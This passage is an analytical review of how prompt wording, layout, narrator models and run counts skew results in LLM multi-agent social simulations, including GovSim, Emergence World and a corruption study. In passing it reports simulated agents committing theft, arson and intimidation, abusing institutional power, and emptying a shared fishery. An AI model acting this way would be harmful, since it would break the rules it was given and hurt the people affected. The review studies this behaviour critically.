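To check Minimal-Control, Zhou and colleagues gave each study's prompt and intended result to five language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B) and asked whether the prompt steered agents towards that result. The abstract reports that 65.3 per cent of prompts exert excessive control "that pre-determines outcomes". Five models judging 34 studies give 170 verdicts, and 65.3 per cent is 111 of them, so the figure is a share of verdicts rather than prompts. In their own coding, Zhou and colleagues found a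 violation in 16 studies, or 47 per cent. This lower figure is the better estimate because, as they explain, the models often treated an assigned personality as excessive control, although the instructions for the check allow personalities. Neither figure shows that a prompt fixed the outcome in advance. Testing that would require new runs with a different prompt.

To test for Unawareness, they showed the same five models each study's prompt and asked them to name the social phenomenon under investigation. The models were right in 81 of 170 cases (47.6 per cent). GPT-4o and Qwen3 did best, at 52.9 per cent, and Llama 4 did worst, at 38.2 per cent. A study failed if at least three of the five models named the phenomenon correctly.

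That check measures whether a model can recognise an experiment when asked to look for one. Asking whether the prompt replicates a social experiment is itself a broad hint. An agent in the middle of a simulation is not asked this and may never consider it. Conversely, a literature may influence a model even if the model fails to name it.

### Five experiments with the script removed

Zhou and colleagues also reran five published simulations with changed prompts, which is better evidence than any coding scheme.

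The first test used the fake-news study. Two of thirty agents with varied personalities received a false story, and then each agent talked to three others in each of 20 rounds. When the prompts included the original instruction to show confirmation bias, 56.1 per cent of agents came to believe the story, compared with 32.8 per cent without it. These agents often wanted independent verification first, and when the false claims were about science, all of them disbelieved the claims within five rounds in nearly every run. Changing five words in each prompt without changing its meaning shifted the levels of belief slightly, but the gap between the two conditions remained. The instruction clearly mattered, but about a third of the agents believed the story without it, so the paper's phrase "largely collapsed" overstates the change.

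The next study concerned social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relations among three people settle into consistent patterns, as when two friends share an enemy. The original prompts told each agent who liked whom. In the new version, the agents had personalities and worked out the relations from a group conversation. The proportion of balanced states fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues introduced the changes separately, making the agents talk had almost no effect, varied personalities lowered the proportion by 14 per cent, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26 per cent. Agents given the original prompts had often cited Heider's theory when explaining their choices. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that recognition affects behaviour.

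But hiding the purpose here also meant hiding the relations. An agent that doesn't know whether the other two are enemies can hardly adjust its own feelings to fit, so part of the drop may come from missing information. Balance didn't disappear either. Zhou and colleagues started ten runs from each of the 64 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. Only five of those combinations, or 8 per cent, are balanced under the paper's definition, which requires feelings to be mutual. The final figure of 34 per cent is well above that.

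In the telephone game, each agent passes a message to the next in its own words. The original prompt included an instruction to relay the message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message drifted much faster, and in several rounds it had changed about as much as in chains where agents were told to be inaccurate. So the accuracy under the original prompt came largely from that phrase. The shorter prompt is not clearly the neutral one, though, because a person who passes on a message normally tries to get it right, and a model with no stated aim may simply be rewriting.

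The fourth study tested whether agents follow the herd. Its prompt stated how many others had chosen each answer to a multiple-choice question. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these totals with a five-round discussion, GPT-4o mini changed its answers much less often, in some conditions hardly at all. However, the researchers instructed the other speakers to favour a particular answer. This is a sensible way to create social pressure, as psychologists do with accomplices, but it means that the researchers scripted everyone except the agent under test. Replacing totals with discussion also changes what the experiment tests, because people do sometimes see totals in real life, such as the number of likes on a post.

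By contrast, the last reproduction strengthened the original result. A 2023 study had given each newcomer a list of how many friends everyone had, and found that popular agents attracted still more friends. In the new version, newcomers instead talked briefly with every existing member and chose up to three friends based on their impressions. With 300 agents, the distribution of friend counts followed the expected power law more closely (a fit of 0.93 on a scale to 1, against 0.56), and its exponent moved towards the −2 found on Twitter. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is fairly weak evidence for a power law, but the pattern did appear without the list.

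The abstract summarises these results by saying that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse". Herding comes closest to vanishing. False belief and balance each fell by about two-fifths, so the artefact is large but doesn't account for the whole of either effect. The popularity effect became stronger. Four of the five reproductions used models from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of these effects may differ today.

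### When is an assigned trait a fault?

Zhou and colleagues classify an instruction as a violation of Minimal-Control if the simulation could run without it but the reported phenomenon might then disappear. Schelling's threshold τ is a violation by that test, because his program still runs with τ at zero but the segregation disappears. Nobody objects to τ, because Schelling assumed a mild preference and reported the pattern it produced across the whole board.

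It seems better to ask whether the prompt states the behaviour that the paper reports as a finding. A study of how fast false stories spread among people with confirmation bias has to give its agents that bias somehow. If it does so in the prompt, the instruction is a core assumption, and the researcher should vary its strength, as one would vary τ. But if the study asks whether confirmation bias emerges in a society of agents, instructing the agents to have that bias assumes the result.

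The audit partly allows for this by accepting personalities, as long as the researcher hasn't chosen the mix to produce the result. But it counts "You are a distrustful person" as a profile and "be sceptical of news" as excessive control, though the two sentences may well have the same effect. The Profile principle also requires traits, so a designer must give agents personalities that affect their behaviour, but not in the direction of the hypothesis.

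It also matters whether the trait differs between the conditions being compared. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, the personas with traumas and triggers were the same under every constitution. They help explain why there was misconduct to reduce, but cannot by themselves explain why one constitution reduced it more than another.

Zhou and colleagues require a study to meet all their principles only if it makes claims about real human societies. They accept that a deliberately simple simulation can isolate a mechanism. Studies that don't meet every principle can still report how a particular language model behaves.

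### Conventions, or recall of the literature?

The hardest case to settle is when the prompt is fairly neutral but the models may have learned how the experiment usually ends. In May 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that populations of language models form social conventions spontaneously. Their agents played the naming game. In each round, the program paired two agents at random and both chose a name from a list. If they chose the same name, each gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. No agent saw the whole population, yet each population settled on a single name.

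Some names also won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference in advance. The researchers called this effect collective bias. A small group of agents that always used a rival name could overturn an established convention.

Within weeks, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, one of them about the code. After a match, the program cuts each agent's list down to the name that matched, which makes another match on that name more likely. Barrie and Törnberg considered it trivial that the agents then kept choosing that name.

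Barrie and Törnberg's main objection was that the models could be repeating text from their training data. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that one should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Agents that form a convention would leave the same record as agents that reproduce the literature on conventions, so we can't use the record to distinguish them. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the names would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. A completely new game might help, but researchers would have to collect human results to compare it with.

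Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered both points in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. Cutting the list is a standard part of the naming game, and it only makes two agents agree, not a whole population. Suppose A and B settle on one name while C and D settle on another. If all four stick to the name that worked, as the models recommend when prompted, A and C will fail to agree whenever they meet. For all four to agree, some of them must give up a name that has worked.

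On whether the models were recalling a memorised game, they pointed out that the prompt mentions only two players. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. Most research on the naming game concerns large populations, so the models do not seem to have recognised that game in particular. An agent following a memorised script would also keep an established convention, but committed minorities managed to overturn it. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents even abandoned a weaker convention for a stronger one without any committed agents.

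These arguments are not equally strong. The naming game became well known because agents with very simple rules reach agreement in it, so agreement among language models under the same updating rule is roughly what anyone would expect. It tells us little about the models, whether or not they have read the literature. The minority result is also weaker evidence than the reply suggests. It rules out a fixed script, but an agent that knows the theory of coordination games would also switch if its partners kept using another name, because that scores points. Simple rule-based models predict such tipping points too.

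Collective bias is the strongest part of the reply. The rules treat all names alike, and no textbook contains a prediction of which of two arbitrary letters will win. The preference has to come from how a particular language model responds to a history of successes and failures. In a broad sense that is still an effect of training, but it isn't recall of a published result. Flint Ashery and colleagues rightly treat it as a finding about language models, since the bias differs from model to model.

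They also accept that contamination can ruin other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People famously reject low offers even though they lose money by doing so. In informal tests in early 2024, most of the models Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The problem can also affect people. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

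### A fishery that comes with the answer

In a simulation called GovSim, one line of the prompt changes the outcome so much that its effect is easy to measure. Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately and at the same time, see what the others took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. A run lasts 12 months.

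The largest sustainable catch is half the stock. If the lake holds h tons and the group takes x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), which is at least h as long as x is no more than h/2. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues tested what they called universalization, the habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to the prompt telling the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. The program filled in the amount from the sustainable threshold. They reported that the sentence significantly increased average survival and allowed some models that had collapsed within the first few months to last the whole year.

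In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment three times for each model and setting. The average survival times, in months, were as follows.

| Model | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B and 13B) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 2.0 | 12.0 |
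| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Without the sentence, each GPT-4o mini agent took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. With it, each caught 120 tons over the year in every run, or exactly 10 tons a month. GPT-4o agents did not empty the lake in either case, but their average catch rose from 71 to 116 tons with the sentence, because they had fished too cautiously without the figure.

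The sentence contains both a moral idea and the result of a calculation, and these runs can't separate their effects. A version that asked agents to imagine everybody doing the same, without giving the amount, would show how much effect the idea has by itself. The exact catches of GPT-4o mini make it likely that the number caused most of the effect. That would still be useful to anybody who wants agents to conserve a resource, but it is weak support for the claim that they cooperate better after reasoning about universal rules.

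The number matters especially because agents fish before their first discussion, and many groups collapse in that first month. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent proposed 10 tons each, the same figure as in the designers' sentence but one it had worked out for itself, and the GPT-4o mini agent agreed. These groups survived the full year in all three runs.

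GovSim also helps test the worry about recognition. In the PIMMUR audit, it passes Minimal-Control but fails Unawareness because the models identify the experiment. Yet most of the models in the reproduction ruined the lake unless the prompt gave them a figure. Writing about shared resources includes both famous collapses and successful management, so a model that recognises the situation still has no single outcome to imitate.

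In *Theory of Scene*, published in September 2026, Yuan, Fang and colleagues used GovSim to compare ways of prompting agents to coordinate without talking. They removed the discussions and left out the universalization sentence, because it would give the agents reasoning "from outside" that a coordination method should produce. Without these aids, agents with a standard prompt survived for 46.5 per cent of the 12 months in the fishery, and those using the team's own method survived for 99 per cent.

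That method is also a prompt, and it directs agents to decide whether they share a resource and, if so, to divide it according to their roles. Since the claim is that this prompt improves coordination, the instructions are the treatment under test, and nobody could mistake them for emergent behaviour. The agents still have to do the calculation, and they can get it wrong. In longer runs of a version about grazing land, half the groups had collapsed by the twelfth round. Typically, these groups had divided half the pasture sensibly for some time and then, in one round, divided all of it.

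### The narrator

In GovSim, code determines what happens to the fish. In other simulations, agents do things that no simple formula can resolve, such as asking a minister for a favour, so a language model determines the outcome. Concordia, a widely used framework, calls this model the Game Master, after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. The Game Master reads what each agent attempts, describes the outcome and updates the shared world. If its prompt mentions a brewing scandal, one will probably break out. Even with a neutral prompt, the model draws on how similar attempts usually turn out in the many stories it learned from.

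Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, took steps to keep prompts from scripting their agents' behaviour. The agents represent government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three regimes labelled communist, socialist and US federal. The Game Master only reacts. It doesn't introduce corruption or change the agents' decisions, and its prompt contains no preferred outcome. It also checks that no agent forces another to act. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, looks for abuses of power in segments of the transcript. A run counts as a governance failure if at least one segment passes a threshold.

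Failure rates varied widely between regimes. With GPT-5 mini as the agents, the simulation failed in 87.5 per cent of communist runs, 30 per cent of socialist runs and 75 per cent of federal runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 40, 10 and 80 per cent. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, at least among models that don't fail almost everywhere. That exclusion helps their case considerably, because failure rates in the socialist regime run from 10 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for three of the four Qwen models, a wider spread than any single model shows across regimes. Most of these figures come from ten runs each, so the 95 per cent interval around Claude's 10 per cent reaches up to 44.5 per cent.

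The neutral narrator removes one source of steering, but the agents' names may still steer the simulation. The communist regime has a Politburo, a central planning agency called Gosplan and an organ of state security, and its opening text describes concentrated executive authority. The socialist one has ministries of equality and public health, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. Language models' training data includes a lot of writing about how a Politburo behaves. If agents with that name abuse their power, the cause may be the concentration of authority, which is the theory under study, or the associations of the name, which are incidental to it.

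Vedanta and Kumaraguru anticipated part of this objection. In some extra runs with GPT-5 mini, they removed the three regime labels from the prompts, and they report the same broad pattern of failures, without giving rates. But removing the word "communist" achieves little if the prompt still mentions the Politburo. A stronger test would keep each structure of authority and give its institutions neutral names, or swap the names between structures.

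The narrator also has more influence than the word "reactive" suggests. By default, it chooses which agent acts next. One of the paper's examples of corruption is "Black market fuel syndicates bribe lower-level transport officers and divert shipments." Neither the syndicates nor the officers are agents in the simulation. An agent or the narrator must have invented them while describing the world, so the score may count corruption in the story as well as corruption by the agents. The appendix also mentions random draws of each agent's "alignment" and a schedule of shocks. If alignment means something like honesty, some agents may have started with dishonest roles.

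The scoring rule adds to the problem because a single flagged segment makes the whole run count as a failure. The main results come from 180 runs and 28,112 segments, or about 156 segments per run if all the segments belong to those runs. Suppose that 1 per cent of innocent segments are flagged by mistake, independently of one another. A clean run would then have a 0.99^156, or 21 per cent, chance of avoiding any false flags, so 79 per cent of clean runs would count as failures. Vedanta and Kumaraguru compared the judge with human readers on 200 segments and found that it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, so they infer that their rates are slightly conservative. That may be true of single segments, but false flags have a larger effect on the failure rate for whole runs.

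They acknowledge that the Game Master may partly cause the differences between regimes. Their appendix lists runs with some of the Game Master's reasoning steps switched off, and marks each as not yet run.

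## How far do seemingly neutral choices move the results of language-model simulations?

A designer who puts a Politburo in a prompt can suspect that the name affects the results, but much else in a prompt seems neutral. Designers have to write a persona as a paragraph, a list or a table, and choose a layout for showing an agent its past moves. Social theories don't specify these formats, so the choices are accessory assumptions, and researchers seldom test an alternative.

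### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested such choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents played ten rounds. In each round, both agents got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Both agents ran on the same language model and had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a four-row table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models.

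GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of their moves when the persona was written as prose, 97 per cent when it was a table and 23.0 per cent when it was bullet points. Switching from prose to bullet points cut their average payoff by 1.48 points a round, or about half. A researcher who tested only one layout could have reported that GPT-5.2 agents sustain cooperation or that they don't, depending on the layout. The largest difference in cooperation rate between any two layouts was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

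The three versions do not match word for word. The prose tells the agent to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet list and the table both include a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". This difference alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated less with the list, because it cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose. The layout must have mattered too. The wording is a more likely explanation for Gemini's drop, because its cooperation fell by about 36 points with both the list and the table.

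Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game. When the prompt described the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more than with the standard labels. No other model's cooperation varied by more than 9 points across the descriptions. Presenting past rounds as a story or a table, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. Gemini's changed by up to 13.8 points, but its runs varied so much that this could be chance.

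Ye and colleagues don't compare the neutral prompts in their two experiments, but GPT-5.2's cooperation rates under them differ by at least 17 points. In the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose persona. In the label experiment, agents with the same persona must have cooperated at most 80.7 per cent of the time with the standard labels, because the rate rose by 19.3 points when the labels changed. The likely reason for the difference is how the prompts introduce the game. In one, agents are asked for "a reasonable action" in each round, and in the other, they are told that the goal is to maximise total points.

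### What interaction does to a small difference

To find out whether interaction makes such effects larger or smaller, Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and the fourth plays Tit for Tat. For each pair of layouts, S(fixed) is the size of the change in cooperation, averaged over the four programs, and S(LLM) is the size of the change when two language-model agents play each other. The measure of amplification is

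A = S(LLM) − S(fixed).

A positive A means that the layout matters more when the agents play each other. In percentage points, the values are as follows.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets, against programs | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Prose to bullets, against each other | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| **A** | +48.1 | +46.2 | +28.7 | −8.7 |
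| Prose to table, against programs | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Prose to table, against each other | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **A** | −57.8 | −28.6 | +28.6 | +2.2 |

Only the last value, DeepSeek's +2.2, is within the noise.

Repeated play could amplify a small difference in how inclined an agent is to defect. Its defection provokes its partner to defect, and the agent then reads about that defection in the history before its next move. The payoffs fit this account. If c is the rate of cooperation and m the share of rounds in which the two agents choose differently, the average payoff is 1 + 2c + m/2. With the bullet points c was 0.23, and the reported payoffs imply that m was below 10 per cent, so the agents made the same choice in more than 90 per cent of rounds. Retaliation would produce that pattern, although two copies of one model with the same prompt might also match without reacting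 to each other.

The table persona had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2. In an earlier version of the experiment, published in May as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose persona when playing a program that always cooperates. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and exploiting it earns 5, so the prose agents must have cooperated in every round and the table agents in none. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the two personas produced almost identical cooperation. A researcher who had tested the layouts only on single agents would have worried much more about the table than the bullet list, although the bullet list had the larger effect when agents played each other.

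However, A doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. An agent facing a program reads that its opponent "follows a fixed external policy", while an agent facing another agent reads that its opponent is "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A player has good reason to probe a fixed policy for weaknesses, and some reason to cooperate with a near copy of itself that will probably reason the same way. This difference in wording alone might explain part of the table persona's change of behaviour. The layout also changes for both players when two agents meet, but for only one when an agent faces a program. Running language-model pairs in which only one player gets the bullet list, with the description of the opponent unchanged, would separate these effects better.

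### A hundred agents on a social network

Ye and colleagues' second experiment is an echo chamber, a network in which people mostly engage with others who share their views. It has 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed stance on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds an agent is active with a probability of 0.3. An active agent sees up to five recent posts by its neighbours and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. Because stances never change, the experiment measures who engages with whom and can't show whether anybody becomes more extreme. Its main outcome measure is stance assortativity,

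r = (share of interactions within stance groups − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance),

which is 0 when agents mix at random and 1 when they engage only with their own group.

Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullet points to prose lowered r by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant with Claude or DeepSeek. The share of interactions within groups, not corrected for chance, fell by 5.1 points with GPT-5.2 and 2.3 with Gemini, but rose by 1.0 with Claude and 7.2 with DeepSeek. Because prose weakened the echo chamber with some models and strengthened it with others, researchers can't apply one correction for layout to every model.

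The GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but the same person to engage with in only 55.1 per cent. Some of that disagreement would appear between two runs with identical prompts, because the feeds diverge as soon as one post differs. The rewriting also changed more than the layout, since the bulleted profile gives the agent's stance as a number from −2 to 2 with a key to the scale, while the prose profile gives it in words.

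Other settings also affected r. Raising the agents' probability of being active from 0.3 to 0.5 increased r by 0.068 to 0.108, depending on the model. Extending their memory from two rounds to four increased r by 0.063 to 0.092 for three models, but not for GPT-5.2. Doubling the feed to ten posts had little effect.

In May, Ye and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse. Activity and memory had no significant effect, while the larger feed strengthened the echo chamber, raising r from 0.247 to 0.277. The May result was for GPT-5.2 alone, and memory made no significant difference to that model in October either, which explains part of the conflict. But in October the effect of activity on GPT-5.2 became significant, and the effect of the feed shrank from 0.030 to 0.001.

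In their May paper, Ye and colleagues compared the two sets of 30 runs as independent groups and did not correct for multiple comparisons. In the October paper, they paired runs that shared a seed and applied a correction. They also replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with V4 Flash in this experiment. Pairing can make a test more sensitive, which may be why the effect of activity became significant.

None of this explains the feed result, because the choice of test does not alter the difference between two averages. The October interval for that difference, from −0.018 to 0.021, excludes the May value. The May result would also have stayed significant after the correction, since multiplying its p-value of 0.014 by three comparisons gives 0.042, which is still below the usual threshold. The two papers must therefore use different runs or a different calculation, and neither paper explains the change. The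 bullet-point effect in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed, from 76 points to 75.2. Thirty runs per condition were enough to reproduce an effect of that size, but not one of a few hundredths.

The small feed effect may also depend on the other settings. Agents have eight neighbours on average, of whom about 2.4 are active in a given round. If the feed reaches back two rounds, as the memory setting suggests, a typical agent has fewer than five posts to see, so raising the limit to ten doesn't add any. The limit might matter in a network where agents have more active neighbours.

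### Changing the system or changing its description

Ye and colleagues sort such choices using the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations (TRAILS). Design-level changes alter the simulated system, such as its model, memory length, network or population. Representation-level changes alter only how the prompt presents the system, through layout, wording, the order of instructions or the format of the history.

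The two kinds of sensitivity affect a claim differently. In the May experiments, 46 per cent of interactions stayed within a stance group when the network had little initial clustering by stance, and about 54 per cent did when it had more. Real networks also differ in this way, so a researcher can use the result to work out which networks the claim applies to. A result that appears with prose and disappears with bullet points can't be used this way, because the formatting doesn't correspond to anything in a society. Ye and colleagues turn this reasoning into a reporting procedure, the Social Simulation Audit Card.

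The line between the two levels is not always clear. Turn order appears in both their lists, as a rule of interaction and as a matter of presentation. They also class the probability of being active as irrelevant to claims about echo chambers, although how often people post is a measurable fact about a platform.

Some things may be impossible to describe neutrally. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used the shared fishery of GovSim and added a passage to the prompts about how the agents regarded one another. In one control condition the passage said that all relations were neutral, and in another they left it out. The two controls produced different outcomes, and the size of the difference depended on the model, though the sizes are uncertain with only five runs per condition. Unlike an agent without the passage,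 an agent that reads the neutral version learns that relations are neutral and also that they are worth considering.

### Wordings and names that made little difference

Some changes of wording have no effect. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic in a town of 100 agents run by ChatGPT. Every day the program gives each agent its name, age, personality traits and state of health, tells it about a new virus and the share of the town newly infected, and asks whether it should stay at home. Agents who go out meet five others and may catch or pass on the virus. Williams and Hosseinichimeh ran each version of the prompt five times, for up to 50 days, and compared the proportion of agents who went out at a given level of infection.

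Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it made no significant difference, with an estimated change of 1.5 points. The baseline town used the 50 most popular male and the 50 most popular female American names. Giving all the agents female names had no detectable effect, and neither did naming half of them Jose and the other half Maria.

Replacing "knows" with "learns", however, reduced the proportion going out by about 10 percentage points. The two words are not exact synonyms. The prompt is the same every day, so an agent that "learns" about the virus hears of it as news each morning. Another version of the prompt described agents as going to work even though they already had enough savings. Williams and Hosseinichimeh expected this to keep more agents at home, but the proportion going out rose by about 9 points. The language model may have inferred that somebody who works without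 needing the money likes going to work.

These effects are small compared with the response to the disease. A rise in new infections from zero to 4 per cent of the town lowers the proportion going out by about 77 percentage points in the regression for "learns" and by about 55 in the regression for savings. People still went out less as infections rose under every change of wording, and this is the pattern the model is meant to study.

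The null results call for some caution because the analysis could have missed an effect of a few points. It treats each simulated day as a separate observation, which gives more than 300 per comparison, but the days within a run depend on one another and each comparison uses only ten runs. Williams and Hosseinichimeh introduce the question of names with the contrast between "Betty" and "Jamal", but none of their experiments directly compares names of that kind. Their cost figures date from June 2023, so they probably tested a version of ChatGPT that is now long outdated.

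The measure also does not capture interaction between agents, because it compares agents facing the same level of infection. In the epidemic, interaction would probably shrink a small difference. If a change of wording sends more people out, infections rise, which then keeps more people at home. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, one defection tends to lead to another, which can make a small difference grow. Whether interaction amplifies the effect of a seemingly neutral choice therefore depends partly on the kind of feedback in the simulated society.

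### Emergence World and the single run

In TRAILS, the language model is a design-level choice, and one widely reported study varied only the model. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a town where ten agents live for 15 days. It has more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, live news and a town hall where the agents can propose and vote on laws. They ran it with each of four models and with a mixture of all four. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin later rebuilt this town for their work on guardrails.

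All the agents had the same rules, which prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The rules appeared in a constitution, in the prompt and in the descriptions of the tools, but nothing enforced them. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who examined the published logs, reporting a crime had no effect and committing one brought the agent nothing of value.

The press treated the results as a ranking of the models. Angelo (2026) reported most of the crime figures below in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and IFLScience quoted the team's figure for the mixed town.

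| Town | Crimes | Length of run | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 days | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 days | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 15 days | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | about 4 days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 7 days | 0 |

The ranking of the towns depends on how crime is measured. Crime here means a successful punch, theft or act of arson. It excludes failed attempts and intimidation, although the agents have a tool for intimidation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues do count intimidation, which made up almost all the crime in their first set of runs.

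Akkil and colleagues also reported running totals rather than rates, which makes towns that die out early look less criminal. Gemini's town recorded nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both averaged about 46 a day. In the mixed town, the total rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, which the team mentioned in its statement to IFLScience.

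Judged by survival alone, Gemini's town did as well as Claude's. That may be why the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, credits both with having "maintained order", although Gemini's town had the most crime of all. On voting, Claude's town falls outside the range that Akkil and colleagues regard as healthy, because its agents cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of the proposals and anything above 85 per cent counts as rubber-stamping.

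Akkil and colleagues write that their study is "not designed to rank models for production deployment" and that its purpose is to demonstrate the platform. But they also treat a high crime count, when every town has the same rules, as evidence that the model and not the environment makes agents coercive. The strength of that causal claim depends on the number of runs, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues put at one per model. Akkil and colleagues instead write that they ran each configuration "several times" with consistent qualitative behaviour, but they don't give the number, and readers can examine only the one representative run shown for each town.

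A single run can prove that an outcome is possible, such as ten Claude agents going 15 days without a recorded crime or a town of Grok agents dying out within four days, but it can't show how often that outcome happens. Even if only 5 per cent of Grok towns collapsed, one run in twenty would end in collapse, so a single collapse is compatible with almost any underlying rate. If n independent runs all collapse, the usual lower limit on the rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 37 per cent for three runs and 55 per cent for five. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many runs "several" means. The ten agents and 15 days of one run don't count as repeated runs, because what happens in a town affects what happens there next.

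A single run per model also doesn't show how much towns with the same model differ, and one of five towns is bound to be the most violent even if the models are identical. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' repeated runs give some indication of the spread. These runs used a later Grok model and a smaller, faster town that ran for three days. Three runs without enforcement produced between 0 and 33 crimes and left between two and seven agents alive. Five later runs, all under one set of rules, produced 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes.

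Given a spread like that, the gap between Claude's 0 crimes and Gemini's 683 probably reflects differences between the models, especially if the unpublished runs looked similar. The difference between 352 crimes in the mixed town and 183 in Grok's isn't enough to conclude which town is more violent.

The crime figures also depend heavily on one persona. In five further runs without enforcement, Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded 191 crimes, and one agent, Anchor, committed 152 of them. Anchor's profile comes from the original Emergence World. Rewriting that profile, or perhaps just reformatting it, might change the town's crime count as much as replacing the model.

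## What can sensitivity analysis detect, and what does it miss?

Rewriting Anchor's profile and running the town again would be a sensitivity analysis of a single input. Researchers usually turn to sensitivity analysis when somebody suspects that a result depends on the simulation's settings. Sensitivity analysis can reveal unexpected dependences, including some that appear only when two settings change together, but it is a poor way to find out that no setting could have changed the result.

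### One input at a time

In the simplest method, the researcher picks a baseline, varies one input across its range while holding the others fixed, then returns it to the baseline and varies the next. With p inputs and five values for each, including the baseline, this takes 4p + 1 runs. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the input that was varied.

The model of harm after a shock, H = s(1 − v)(1 − d)^k, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the shock s is 100, the veto v is 0 or 0.5, the decay rate d is 0.05 or 0.20, and harm is measured after k = 5 or 20 steps. With no veto and a decay rate of 0.05, harm is 77.4 after 5 steps and 35.8 after 20. With no veto and a decay rate of 0.20, it is 32.8 after 5 steps and 1.2 after 20. A veto of 0.5 halves each figure.

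| | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.05 | 77.4 | 35.8 |
| d = 0.20 | 32.8 | 1.2 |

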